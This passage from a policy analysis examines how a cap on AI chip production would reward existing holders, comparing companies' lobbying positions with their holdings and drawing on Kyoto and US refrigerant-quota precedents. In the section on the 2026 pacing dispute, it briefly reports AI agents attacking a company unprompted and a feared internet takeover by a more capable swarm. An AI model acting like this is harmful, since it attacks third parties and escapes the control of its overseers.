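1. **Calculate the net gain** under the exact rules the company supports, using a range of rents and expansion plans. If the company loses in every reasonable case, profit from scarcity does not explain its position, although it might still hope to improve its reputation or head off a stricter law.

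2. **Check the timing.** Support is more credible if the company backed limits when it owned few chips and expected to buy many. A change of position soon after a large purchase suggests self-interest, unless new evidence about AI risks appeared at the same time, as new evidence about ozone did in 1988.

3. **Look at the details the company lobbies for.** Some requests affect how much compute the world will have, while others mainly affect who profits, such as a baseline date just after the company's latest purchase. In the example above, permission to buy 100,000 chips at the old price is worth $5.15 billion to the company compared with a complete halt. Draft amendments and private submissions are better evidence of such requests than speeches.

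4. **Ask whether the company would accept a charge equal to its net gain.** In the $4.3 billion case, a company that agreed to pay the whole amount and still supported the cap would need some other reason for doing so. The regulator should not use the windfall alone, because a company already losing $0.85 billion would be $4.5 billion worse off if it also had to pay $3.65 billion, and could sincerely refuse. Even when a company would gain, refusing the charge is only weak evidence of cynicism, since almost any company would rather not pay. Agreeing to a charge in the text of the law is much stronger evidence of sincerity than a general promise to share the gains.

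## Comparing AI companies' positions with their holdings

No large AI company is known to have endorsed a production cap, so a regulator cannot yet apply the net-gain test to real lobbying for one. But companies have taken positions on three other measures: the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the GAIN AI Act that Congress considered later that year, and the 2026 proposals to slow frontier development. Their positions give some idea of whether companies support rules that suit their holdings. They are a poor guide to what the same companies would say about a cap, because a cap would raise the rent on chips in the United States, while these measures would, if anything, have lowered it.

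### What each measure would have done to chip supply

The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The rule let the United States and 18 allies buy advanced chips almost freely and kept a near-total ban on sales to countries under arms embargo, including China. Most other countries faced limits, typically about 50,000 high-end chips each between 2025 and 2027. Approved operators could import more. American cloud companies could get general permission to build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing power at home and no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

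The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other embargoed countries. The Senate put it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final text.

Suppose factories make 100 chips a month and sell 60 to American buyers, 10 to China and 30 to everyone else. A priority rule that diverts China's 10 chips gives American buyers up to 70. A limit that halves sales to everyone else frees another 15. A production cap of 50 chips, shared out in the same proportions, leaves American buyers with 30. A company short of chips in the United States could therefore support both trade measures and oppose a cap for the same reason.

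The 2026 proposals would not limit how many chips factories make. A limit on the compute that labs use for research would directly reduce demand for chips, as Parekh points out, while a rule that blocks unsafe models would affect demand only indirectly. A lab that had to wait before training its next model could also use the chips to serve customers.

### Where the companies stood

A dash in the table means that the company's own position is not clearly documented.

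| Company | Compute | Diffusion Rule | GAIN AI Act | Slowing frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| AMD | Sells chips | Critical | – | – |
| Google | Mostly owned | Critical | No position in November 2025 | Head of its AI lab's board in favour |
| Microsoft | Owned, plus some rented | Wanted the country limits removed | Supported | In favour, with reservations |
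| Amazon | Mostly owned | Trade group opposed | Reportedly supported in private | – |
| Meta | Mostly owned | Trade group opposed | No position in November 2025 | Opposed |
| Oracle | Mostly owned | Opposed | – | – |
| OpenAI | Almost all rented | Wanted changes, then welcomed repeal | – | In favour |
| Anthropic | Almost all rented | Supported, with changes | Supported | Proposed it |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Mostly owned | – | – | In favour |
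| Cohere | Rented | – | – | Sceptical |

Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the Diffusion Rule misguided in a blog post on the day the government announced it. Oracle's Ken Glueck claimed that the rule would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80%. That figure seems too high given how many chips American companies buy for use at home. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that foreign customers who couldn't get American technology would turn to other suppliers.

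The cloud companies objected mainly to the limits on where they could build. Google told the White House in March 2025 that the rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted to keep the security standards but drop the limits on countries such as Switzerland, Poland and India. Amazon and Meta belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that had urged the government not to issue the rule.

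Anthropic was the only company in the table to defend the rule clearly. In its April 2025 submission, it asked for more enforcement funding and a lower threshold for purchases without a licence, but it also proposed letting countries with secure data centres buy more. It gave national security as its reason. The rule would also have left more chips in the places where Anthropic rents them.

OpenAI rents its chips too, but it took a different position. In March 2025 it proposed keeping the three groups of countries and moving more countries into the top group. At the May hearing, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was glad to see the rule go. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had launched a programme to build data centres in other countries, and within weeks it announced one in the United Arab Emirates, which the rule would have restricted.

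The GAIN AI Act divided chipmakers from some of their biggest customers. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that officials from Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. Anthropic also backed it. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers in order to serve foreign ones, so the bill would solve a problem that did not exist. Within months, American customers could not find chips to rent, which makes Nvidia's reply less convincing. However, the 2026 shortage had several causes, and sales to China may not have been one of them.

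### The 2026 dispute over pacing

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI systems had started to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

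Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says pacing does not mean halting training, and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

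Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leading labs responded in less than a day. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed ninety minutes later that the frontier needed pacing. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), Altman expected progress to stay rapid, though slower than it could be. Musk had suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each new model, because they understand the technology better than officials do and have an incentive to keep each other honest. Hassabis had proposed a standards body, probably funded by industry. Musk's or Hassabis's proposal might matter more to a newcomer than the slowdown itself, since established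 labs would be reviewing its model or paying the people who did. Competitors have an incentive to find real faults, but also to exaggerate small ones.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that customers would not want AI agents that disobeyed them, so each lab already had a reason to make its models safe. As an example, he said Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed new laws. He thought companies should pause to fix unsafe products but otherwise "run as fast as they can".

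Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, describes Huang's position as hardening because he told labs in August to pace themselves if they felt out of control, then told CBS in September that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. His view of the danger, or at least how he talked about it, may have changed, but in both months he left each company to decide its own pace.

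Two companies were harder to classify. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed deliberate pacing and outside evaluators but did not want a handful of organisations to control the process. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar objection, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (The Canadian Press, 2026). He also challenged predictions of doom at a Montreal conference, according to *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026). Gomez questioned the case for a slowdown and who would run it, which is not quite the same as opposing any slowdown.

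On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Parekh explains that government could block a training run as well as a release. Hours after Amodei's piece, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but they named no role for government and no means of enforcement.

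Of these proposals, an option in the September essay came closest to limiting chips, though it would not have capped production. Parekh reports that Amodei had suggested limiting the compute companies use for research on new capabilities, as an alternative to blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. By November he preferred thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer. The second essay also calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

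Meta and Nvidia opposed a slowdown but accepted some oversight. They were among six companies that agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

### Accusations of self-interest

Critics saw the September essay as an attempt by the leaders to protect their position. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Hsiao (2026) reports in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* that Huang had suggested alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks doubled as a sales pitch. The same suspicion applies to Huang, because a slowdown might reduce the need for the chips he sells.

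Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful case. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because if they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking.

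*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) points to another possible motive for slowing down, since spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A coordinated slowdown would let every lab spend less on the race without falling behind. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that by December the second essay had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

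In the first essay, Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This gives the critics some support, because a rule that delays everyone by the same amount keeps the leader in front. The rule would also help a company that wants to be careful, because a lab that slows down alone loses customers to labs that don't. The sentence is therefore consistent with both commercial self-interest and concern for safety.

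The companies met part of Sacks's challenge. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Anthropic brought in embedded evaluators, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model could help improve the next one. Parekh notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law. The gap weakens the claim that Anthropic is already making the sacrifice it asks of others. It also weakens Karpf's complaint that Amodei only wants the government to require what Anthropic already does, since the law would make Anthropic wait four to six times as long.

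Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of these steps. If investors had expected the delays to cost the company much, the price should have fallen. This is much weaker evidence than an event study, though, because it covers only one morning, isn't adjusted for movements in the wider market, and comes a week after the shares had dipped below their issue price.

In the first essay, Amodei mentions the charge of regulatory capture and answers that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". In the second, he adds that the company has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check how much it gave up, or whether it had commercial reasons for the same choices.

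The legal terms Amodei asks for are better evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that wanted the law to protect it would normally ask for the opposite on both points. As Lawfare observes, Amodei has also repeatedly argued for fewer hurdles for small companies that do not work at the frontier. That would protect most start-ups, but not one trying to catch up with Anthropic.

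In the same essay, Amodei asks Congress to pass three bills aimed at holding China back: the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts. His argument for pacing gives him a reason to support them, because he thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead China, so a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. Restricting chip exports could also leave more chips for American renters such as Anthropic. As with the Diffusion Rule, both his stated reason and his company's interest would lead him to support the bills, so his support is weak evidence of which one motivates him.

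On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work could go ahead without one.

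Public endorsements of the same essay are weak evidence of an agreement, because each executive could have reached the same view separately. The suit also has limited relevance to a production cap, because American antitrust law generally lets competitors campaign together for a law, even one that would raise their profits. Chip owners would run a much greater legal risk by privately agreeing to buy fewer chips than by lobbying Congress to limit production.

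### How well holdings predict positions

Whether a company sells chips is the best predictor of its position. Nvidia opposed all three measures, and AMD criticised the only one on which its view is clear. Both companies would have lost customers under each trade measure, and a slowdown might have reduced their orders. However, the evidence is only four positions from two companies, and Huang's belief that market forces are enough would lead to the same positions.

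Chip ownership poorly explains cloud companies' positions on the GAIN AI Act, which would have brought more chips into the American market. If these companies had mainly wanted to protect the scarcity rent on their installed chips, they should have opposed the act. Microsoft supported it, and Amazon reportedly did too. Both acted like buyers who wanted to expand, which suggests that in late 2025 they would have opposed a tight cap unless it guaranteed them a share of new production.

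The big chip owners mostly objected to the Diffusion Rule, but their plans abroad explain this better than the chips they already had. Such plans also explain the position of OpenAI, which owned almost no chips and turned against the rule as it began to plan foreign data centres. Only Anthropic's record on both trade measures clearly fits what a company renting chips in the United States would want.

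The difference between owners and renters almost disappears on pacing. Eight companies in the table expressed a view. Of the four owners, Google and SpaceX were in favour, Meta was against and Microsoft had reservations. Of the three renters, OpenAI and Anthropic were in favour and Cohere was sceptical. Nvidia, which sells chips, was against it.

Meta and SpaceX are the hardest pair to explain because they took opposite sides even though both own most of their compute and build large models. SpaceX's leases to Anthropic give it a stake in Anthropic's success, but Musk had warned about AI for years before SpaceX signed them. Cohere is also hard to explain. It rents its chips, as Anthropic does, but Nvidia and AMD are among its investors, and it is too small to benefit from a rule that keeps the leaders in front.

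The critics' own explanation fits the pacing dispute better than holdings do. The four unreserved supporters are the four companies that Berkowitz calls the biggest AI labs. The chance of drawing exactly those four at random from the eight companies is 1 in 70. That figure overstates the evidence, because the explanation came after the positions were known and because three of the four were responding to the same essay on the same day. The match also depends on how the labs are ranked, since a ranking by compute used at the end of 2025 would put Meta in the top four instead of SpaceX. The leading labs have also seen the most capable models before anyone else, so they might be the first to worry even if they had nothing to gain.

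Eleven companies are too few to separate these explanations, and they are not independent of each other, because the cloud companies own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Some positions also changed quickly, so a table drawn up in early 2025 would have looked different. OpenAI went from proposing changes to the Diffusion Rule to welcoming its repeal in two months, Amodei changed his preferred method of pacing in eleven weeks, and Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

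Ten of the table's 33 positions are missing, and several others come from an executive's social media post or from a trade group that represents many members. A dash does not mean that a company took no position, because companies may say more in private. Amazon's support for the GAIN AI Act became public only because the Journal reported its conversations with Senate staff.

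## Choosing the baseline date and what counts as a holding

If a cap rewards past holdings, choosing a different baseline can move billions of dollars between companies without changing the number of chips in the world. The choice matters more for AI chips than for most goods because the stock grows so fast. A baseline at the end of 2024 would exclude two thirds of the chips that existed a year later.

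### The choice of date

| Baseline | Who gains | How companies can game it |
|---|---|---|
| A past date, before anyone proposed a cap | Companies that bought early and have grown slowly or shrunk since | Lobbying over which year to use, reinterpreting old records, buying a company for its history |
| The day of the announcement | Companies that have just received large orders | Buying early on a leak or a good guess, backdating contracts |
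| An average over several years | Companies with steady holdings | Lobbying over which years to include, buying heavily in the last one |
| A future date | Companies with cash to spend, and chipmakers | Stockpiling until the date arrives |

Suppose three firms hold the following numbers of chips. The government then caps production at 30 chips a year and allocates them in proportion to each firm's past share.

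| Baseline | Holdings of A, B and C | Shares | New chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 40, 10, 0 | 80%, 20%, 0% | 24, 6, 0 |
| End of year 2 | 50, 30, 5 | 59%, 35%, 6% | 17.6, 10.6, 1.8 |
| End of year 3 | 50, 60, 40 | 33%, 40%, 27% | 10, 12, 8 |
| Average of the three | 46.7, 33.3, 15 | 49%, 35%, 16% | 14.7, 10.5, 4.7 |

Firm A's share falls from 80% to 33% as the date moves, even though it never sells a chip. Firm C gets none of the new chips under the first date and more than a quarter of them under the third. Firm B gets 35% under both the second date and the average, so it has no reason to side with A or C when they disagree over which of those two to use.

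Suppose the government announced at the end of year 2 that holdings at the end of year 3 would count, and that without this news B would have stopped at 40 chips and C at 15, giving shares of 48% for A, 38% for B and 14% for C. Stockpiling nearly doubles C's share at A's expense and adds 45 chips to the world's stock, equal to a year and a half of production under the cap.

A firm can gain more from stockpiling a chip than the chip costs. When C holds 15 of 105 chips, one more raises its share by about 0.8 percentage points, which entitles it to 1.2 extra chips over five years of capped production. In the earlier worked example, permission to buy a chip at its old price was worth $36,500, so a chip costing $21,500 would bring rights worth about $44,000, or somewhat less because they arrive over five years. Each extra chip brings less as other firms stockpile too. But even when C holds 40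 of 150, one more brings rights worth about $27,000, so C would gain by buying chips even if it never used them.

A past baseline date removes this incentive, but anyone who expects a cap still has a reason to stockpile chips, because they will become more valuable. To limit that stockpiling, a government would have to start the cap soon after announcing it or restrict unusually large purchases in the meantime.

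### Owned, leased, ordered or under construction

A definition based on ownership still has to specify whether chips count before they are running. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 781,000 were running and the rest were waiting for a data centre. Counting only running chips would penalise companies held up by a late power connection, while counting every delivered chip would reward stockpiling. A rule based purely on ownership could also make Nvidia a large holder, since it had $21 billion of inventory at that time.

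Several parties can have a claim to the same chip. Outside investors own part of SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre. At a large site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, other companies own the buildings and OpenAI uses the computing power. The law should credit each chip only once, because if both Oracle and OpenAI received full credit for the same chip, everyone else's share would shrink.

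Crediting leased chips to the companies that rent them would help OpenAI and Anthropic and hurt the chips' owners. It would also encourage companies to sign long leases that either side could cancel soon after the baseline date. Splitting the credit between owner and renter according to how long the lease binds the owner would reduce the benefit of doing this.

Orders can matter as much as chips in use. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic placed $21 billion of orders for Google's TPUv7 chips in late 2025 and early 2026, and assumes that few or none arrived in 2025. The gigawatt of capacity planned for 2026 would require roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which is more than all the compute Anthropic was using in December 2025. If the baseline counted only chips owned on 31 December 2025, Anthropic would have almost no holdings, but counting orders could make it one of the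 larger holders.

But an order costs little to place if the buyer can cancel it. A data centre under construction is even weaker evidence, because its owner may not have chosen a chip supplier. A designer could count only orders for which the buyer had paid a non-refundable deposit before the announcement, and weight each order by the amount paid. This would favour companies rich enough to pay early.

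### Converting old chips

If the law counted chips rather than computing power, a company with 1,000 A100s from 2020 would have the same holding as one with 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, which are about eight times as fast. If the first company could replace its chips one for one, its compute would grow eightfold under a cap meant to limit growth. Companies would also buy up cheap old chips before the baseline date so they could later replace them with faster ones.

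Counting in H100-equivalents avoids this but leaves the formula open to dispute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, then compares the result with the H100's, but it doesn't specify which number of bits to use. By Nvidia's published speeds, a B300 performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which makes it 2.5 H100-equivalents, or about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations, which makes it 3.8. Owners of B300s would gain about 50% more under the 4-bit count.

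The draft treaty also treats broken and retired chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. This makes sense for catching hidden data centres, but if the same register decided who got new chips, scrap would become valuable. The treaty sets a 120-day deadline for the register of chip clusters, so if shares depended on that register, companies would have four months to stockpile.

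### Counting by company or by country

A national cap would probably divide chips among companies, while an international one might divide them among countries and leave each government to share out its portion. In that case, governments have to decide whether a chip in a Norwegian data centre owned by Microsoft counts as Norwegian or American. Counting by location helps countries that host many data centres and encourages them to attract chips before the baseline date. Counting by the owner's nationality helps the United States most, since the largest owners are American, and gives companies a reason to move a subsidiary's headquarters.

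Smuggled chips are especially hard to handle when countries do the counting. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in violation of US export controls, compared with about 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia compute bought officially since 2022. Crediting smuggled chips would reward the smugglers and could increase China's credited Nvidia holdings up to fivefold. Refusing credit would give the chips' owners another reason to hide them. An amnesty that let owners keep the chips they declared, but not use them to claim new ones, would reduce both problems.

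### Kyoto's 1990 baseline

The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in 1997, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. Each country received a number of tradeable permits, one for each tonne:

permits = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5 years

The usual base year was 1990. The European Union's target was 92% of its base-year emissions, Japan's 94%, Russia's and Ukraine's 100%, and Australia's 108%.

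Governments chose 1990 mainly because they had used it before. The UN climate convention of 1992 asked industrialised countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade, and 1990 was then about the most recent year with usable figures. By 1997 it also suited Germany, whose emissions had fallen as East German industry closed, and Britain, whose emissions had fallen as its power stations switched from coal to gas. A later base year would have excluded both reductions and suited the United States, whose emissions had risen.

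Former communist countries could choose a baseline from before their economies shrank instead of 1990, so Bulgaria and Poland used 1988, Romania 1989, Slovenia 1986, and Hungary the average of 1985 to 1987. Any country could use 1995 for three groups of industrial gases, for which 1990 data were often poor. Many countries were using more of these gases by 1995, so the later year gave them a higher baseline.

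Australia kept 1990 as its base year but obtained a change in which emissions counted. Article 3.7 of the Kyoto Protocol let a country whose land use and forests had been a net source of emissions in 1990 add emissions from land clearing to its base year. Clearing made up about a quarter of Australia's 1990 total and had already fallen by the time of the conference. Suppose the 1990 total was 100, with 24 from clearing. Under a limit of 108, halving the clearing would let all other emissions rise from 76 to 96, or by 26%.

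The largest gains went to Russia and Ukraine, whose industrial output collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up. Russia received permits for about 16.6 billion tonnes over the five years and emitted about 11 billion. Ukraine received permits for 4.6 billion and emitted about 2 billion. Critics called the difference "hot air" because neither country had to cut anything to obtain it. With the other former communist countries included, the surplus was 11 to 13 billion tonnes, depending on what is counted. That is more than two years of the EU's emissions. Most of the collapse had happened before negotiators set the targets, so the surplus was not a forecasting error.

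If other countries had bought and used the whole surplus, they could have avoided most of their own cuts. But governments directly sold permits for only a few hundred million tonnes. The sellers were the Czech Republic, Ukraine, Hungary, Poland and several smaller countries, and Japan and Spain were among the main buyers. Russia sold hardly any this way, and European companies could not use these permits in the EU's carbon market.

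More of the surplus left through the protocol's Joint Implementation scheme, which let a country convert permits into credits for projects that cut emissions. European companies could use those credits. Ukraine and Russia issued most of the roughly 870 million credits. The Stockholm Environment Institute estimated in 2015 that about three quarters of the scheme's credits probably did not represent additional cuts.

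Buyers did not want to be seen paying for nothing, so many sales came with a green investment scheme, in which the seller promised to spend the money on reducing emissions. The Czech government paid for home insulation. Estonia exchanged permits with Mitsubishi for about 500 electric cars and a charging network. These schemes could use an unearned gain to fund real emissions cuts, but only if the seller kept its promise. In Ukraine, the next government accused the one that had made the sale of spending Japan's payment on pensions, which the earlier government denied.

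Governments tightened the rules at Doha in 2012, when they agreed targets for 2013 to 2020. A country had to cancel any part of its new allocation that exceeded eight times its average annual emissions in 2008–2010. This effectively replaced 1990 with a recent baseline for countries whose emissions had collapsed. A country could use permits saved from the first period only if its emissions exceeded its new allocation, and could buy other countries' saved permits only up to 2% of its own first-period allocation. The EU, Japan, Australia, Norway and Switzerland, among others, said they would not buy any. Russia took no target for the second period, so its surplus became useless. The amendment came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed.

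Defenders of the surplus say it persuaded countries to join. To take effect, the protocol had to be ratified by countries that had produced 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced 36%, withdrew in 2001, and without Russia's 17% the remaining countries could reach at most 47%. Russia would hardly have accepted a limit near its emissions of the late 1990s, because that would have restricted its recovery from a depression.

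This is a good argument for letting Russia emit at its 1990 level, but a weaker one for letting it sell or save permits it did not need. By the time Russia ratified in 2004, the biggest likely buyer had left. Russia had also just secured the EU's support for joining the World Trade Organization, which may have persuaded it more than the permits did. If the bargain has to include a surplus, rights that expire and cannot be sold do less damage later.

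### Dividing the American refrigerant quota

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are refrigerants that trap hundreds to thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. In December 2020 Congress passed the AIM Act, which cuts their production and consumption by 85% by 2036. The federal appeals court ruling *IGas Holdings, Inc., et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2025) describes how the act works. The act sets the national limit as a percentage of a baseline, which is average HFC use in 2011–2013 plus small percentages of the 1989 figures for two older kinds of refrigerant. The limit was 90% of the baseline until 2023, is 60% until 2028, and then falls in steps to 15%.

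The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a separate baseline to divide this total among companies. It averages each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019:

company's share = its three-year average ÷ the sum of all companies' averages

Letting each company choose its best years mostly increases the total against which every company's share is calculated, so it is less generous than it sounds. In 2022, when the national limit on hydrofluorocarbons was 10% below its baseline, each ordinary holder received 32% less than its own three-year average. According to EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021), Honeywell received 30% of that year's consumption allowances, and the five largest holders together received 72%.

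EPA also set allowances aside for newcomers. Each could receive up to 200,000 units, or 0.07% of the national limit, and could not sell them in the first two years. EPA accepted 38 of 45 applicants and gave 27 of them the maximum (EPA, 2022). It rejected the others for incomplete applications, for having imported HFCs before, or for family or business ties to existing holders. Rejecting applicants with such ties stopped incumbents from claiming more through a relative or a subsidiary. Large companies could still qualify as newcomers, as the retail chain Advance Auto Parts did.

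The newcomers received 6.7 million units in total, about 2.5% of the limit, and EPA divided the rest of the pool among existing holders. It never opened a second pool. From 2024 it assigned the newcomers a hypothetical history so that their allowances would shrink at the same rate as everyone else's. For example, it credited a company that had received 200,000 units with a three-year average of about 293,000. The 38 newcomers became incumbents, and anyone who arrived later had to buy allowances or refrigerant from a holder.

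The main dispute was over leaving out 2020 and 2021. EPA (2023) argued that the pandemic had distorted both years and that companies had stockpiled because they expected the law. Imports in 2021 were 215% of the 2020 level, whereas the largest annual rise in the previous decade had been to 167% of the prior year's level. Five companies, some of which had imported few or no HFCs before, accounted for about 97% of the net increase. EPA thought that certain companies were speculating that future allocations would be based on past imports.

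Importers replied that an average already limits the effect of one exceptional year. EPA answered that if both 2020 and 2021 counted, they could be two of a stockpiler's three best years. The importers had a stronger case for counting 2020 but not 2021. The act passed only in the last week of 2020, and total supply that year was slightly below 2019. EPA pointed out that Congress had held a hearing in January 2020 and that senators had announced a deal in September, so companies had some warning and could have stockpiled that year. But the figures give much stronger evidence of stockpiling in 2021.

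IGas, an importer with the fourth-largest consumption allowance, sued over EPA's exclusion of 2020 data. Choice Refrigerants argued that Congress had given EPA unlimited power to decide who could take part in the market. The D.C. Circuit rejected both claims in August 2025. It held that EPA could reasonably treat 2020 as unrepresentative, which IGas had partly conceded in its comments. It also held that EPA could keep using the earlier years to avoid disrupting the market. Because those reasons were enough, the court did not rule on stockpiling. The Supreme Court declined to hear Choice's case in June 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*, but that petition did not concern the 2020 data.

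### What carries over to chips

A chip cap should fix the total separately from the shares, as the HFC programme does. Kyoto's total was the sum of what each country had negotiated, so every favourable base year raised the total emissions allowed. Congress set the HFC total by formula, so a larger share for Honeywell had to come from other companies. Those companies therefore had a reason to object, which Kyoto's negotiators often lacked.

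Expiry dates also help prevent a surplus of unused rights like Russia's. EPA (2025) requires companies to use their 2026 allowances within that year, although they can still stockpile the refrigerant itself, as one importer said it had done before the programme began. A right to buy new chips could expire in the same way, but the chips bought with it would last for years.

EPA's long averaging period would work badly for chips. If a company's holdings triple every year, the last year makes up 69% of a three-year total, so averaging gives little protection against a late surge. A window ending several years before the cap would protect better but would leave out most of the chips now in use. A single date shortly before the first serious proposal is probably the least bad choice, even though it will disadvantage some companies whose large orders have not yet arrived.

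Chips might be harder to stockpile than HFC refrigerants, which keep for years in a tank. A stored chip earns nothing and is soon out of date. Factories were also sold out for much of 2026, so a rush to buy would have affected who got chips and what chipmakers charged more than how many were made. Stockpiling chips would also be easier to spot. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 CoreWeave was installing chips about five weeks after buying them, so a regulator could question a company that suddenly took six months.

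Refrigerant importers and chip owners differ most in what they have before they receive any rights. An importer no longer has the refrigerant it sold, so its allowances are most of what it retains from its past business. A chip owner still has its chips, which the cap has made more valuable. If it also receives new chips in proportion to them, it benefits twice from the same purchase, even before considering whether it should pay for the new ones. This weakens the case for allocating new production by past holdings at all and strengthens the case for a large reserve for newcomers.

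A reserve on EPA's scale would be too small to support new frontier developers. If factories could make 1.6 million H100-equivalents a year, a tenth of the stock running at the end of 2025, a 2.5% reserve would be 40,000. Each of 38 companies would get about 1,050. That could support a small developer or a company applying AI to biology, but all 38 shares together would come to less than a tenth of the compute SpaceXAI was using. Supporting new frontier developers would require a much larger reserve with fewer recipients, reopened every few years so that later entrants could also get a share.

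## Deciding whether existing holders owe anything for the gain

Owners of installed chips bought them legally, at a time when anyone with enough money could order the same ones. When a government later limits production to slow AI development, the limit makes these owners richer and stops other companies from acquiring chips as they did. The owners did nothing wrong, so if they owe anything, it must be because of the gain itself.

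A cap can produce two kinds of gain for existing holders. Their installed chips rise in value, by $36,500 each in the earlier worked example. If the law also lets them buy new chips at the old price, it gives them a valuable right for free. Some arguments for making holders pay apply much better to the free right than to the rise in value.

### Unearned gains and shared burdens

The simplest argument that holders owe something is that they did nothing to produce the gain. A speaker in the 1947 debate recorded in Hansard's *Town and Country Planning Bill* argued that owners can develop land profitably only because the community has provided roads, sewers and water. Chip owners have even less claim to have earned their gain, because it comes from a law that stops factories from making more chips.

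But this argument would also require owners of H100s to hand over the extra rent from the 2026 shortage, which they did nothing to cause either, and few people think they should. An owner has a weaker claim to keep an unearned gain, but it does not follow that anyone else has a better claim to it.

That other claim could be the beneficiary-pays principle, which holds that people who benefit from a harm to others should help to put it right, even if they did not cause it. The political philosopher Daniel Butt defends the principle for benefits that come from injustice, arguing that someone who sincerely condemns a wrong should not want to keep what they gained from it. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, mentions a similar argument about climate change, that rich countries should accept lower emission targets partly because they still benefit from past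 emissions.

Critics reply that only luck connects an innocent beneficiary to the wrong. If one company gets rich from a cap and another gets equally rich from a lucky bet on software, it is unclear why only the first should help the people the cap excludes. Butt's version also doesn't apply well to a chip cap, because a justified cap is not an injustice.

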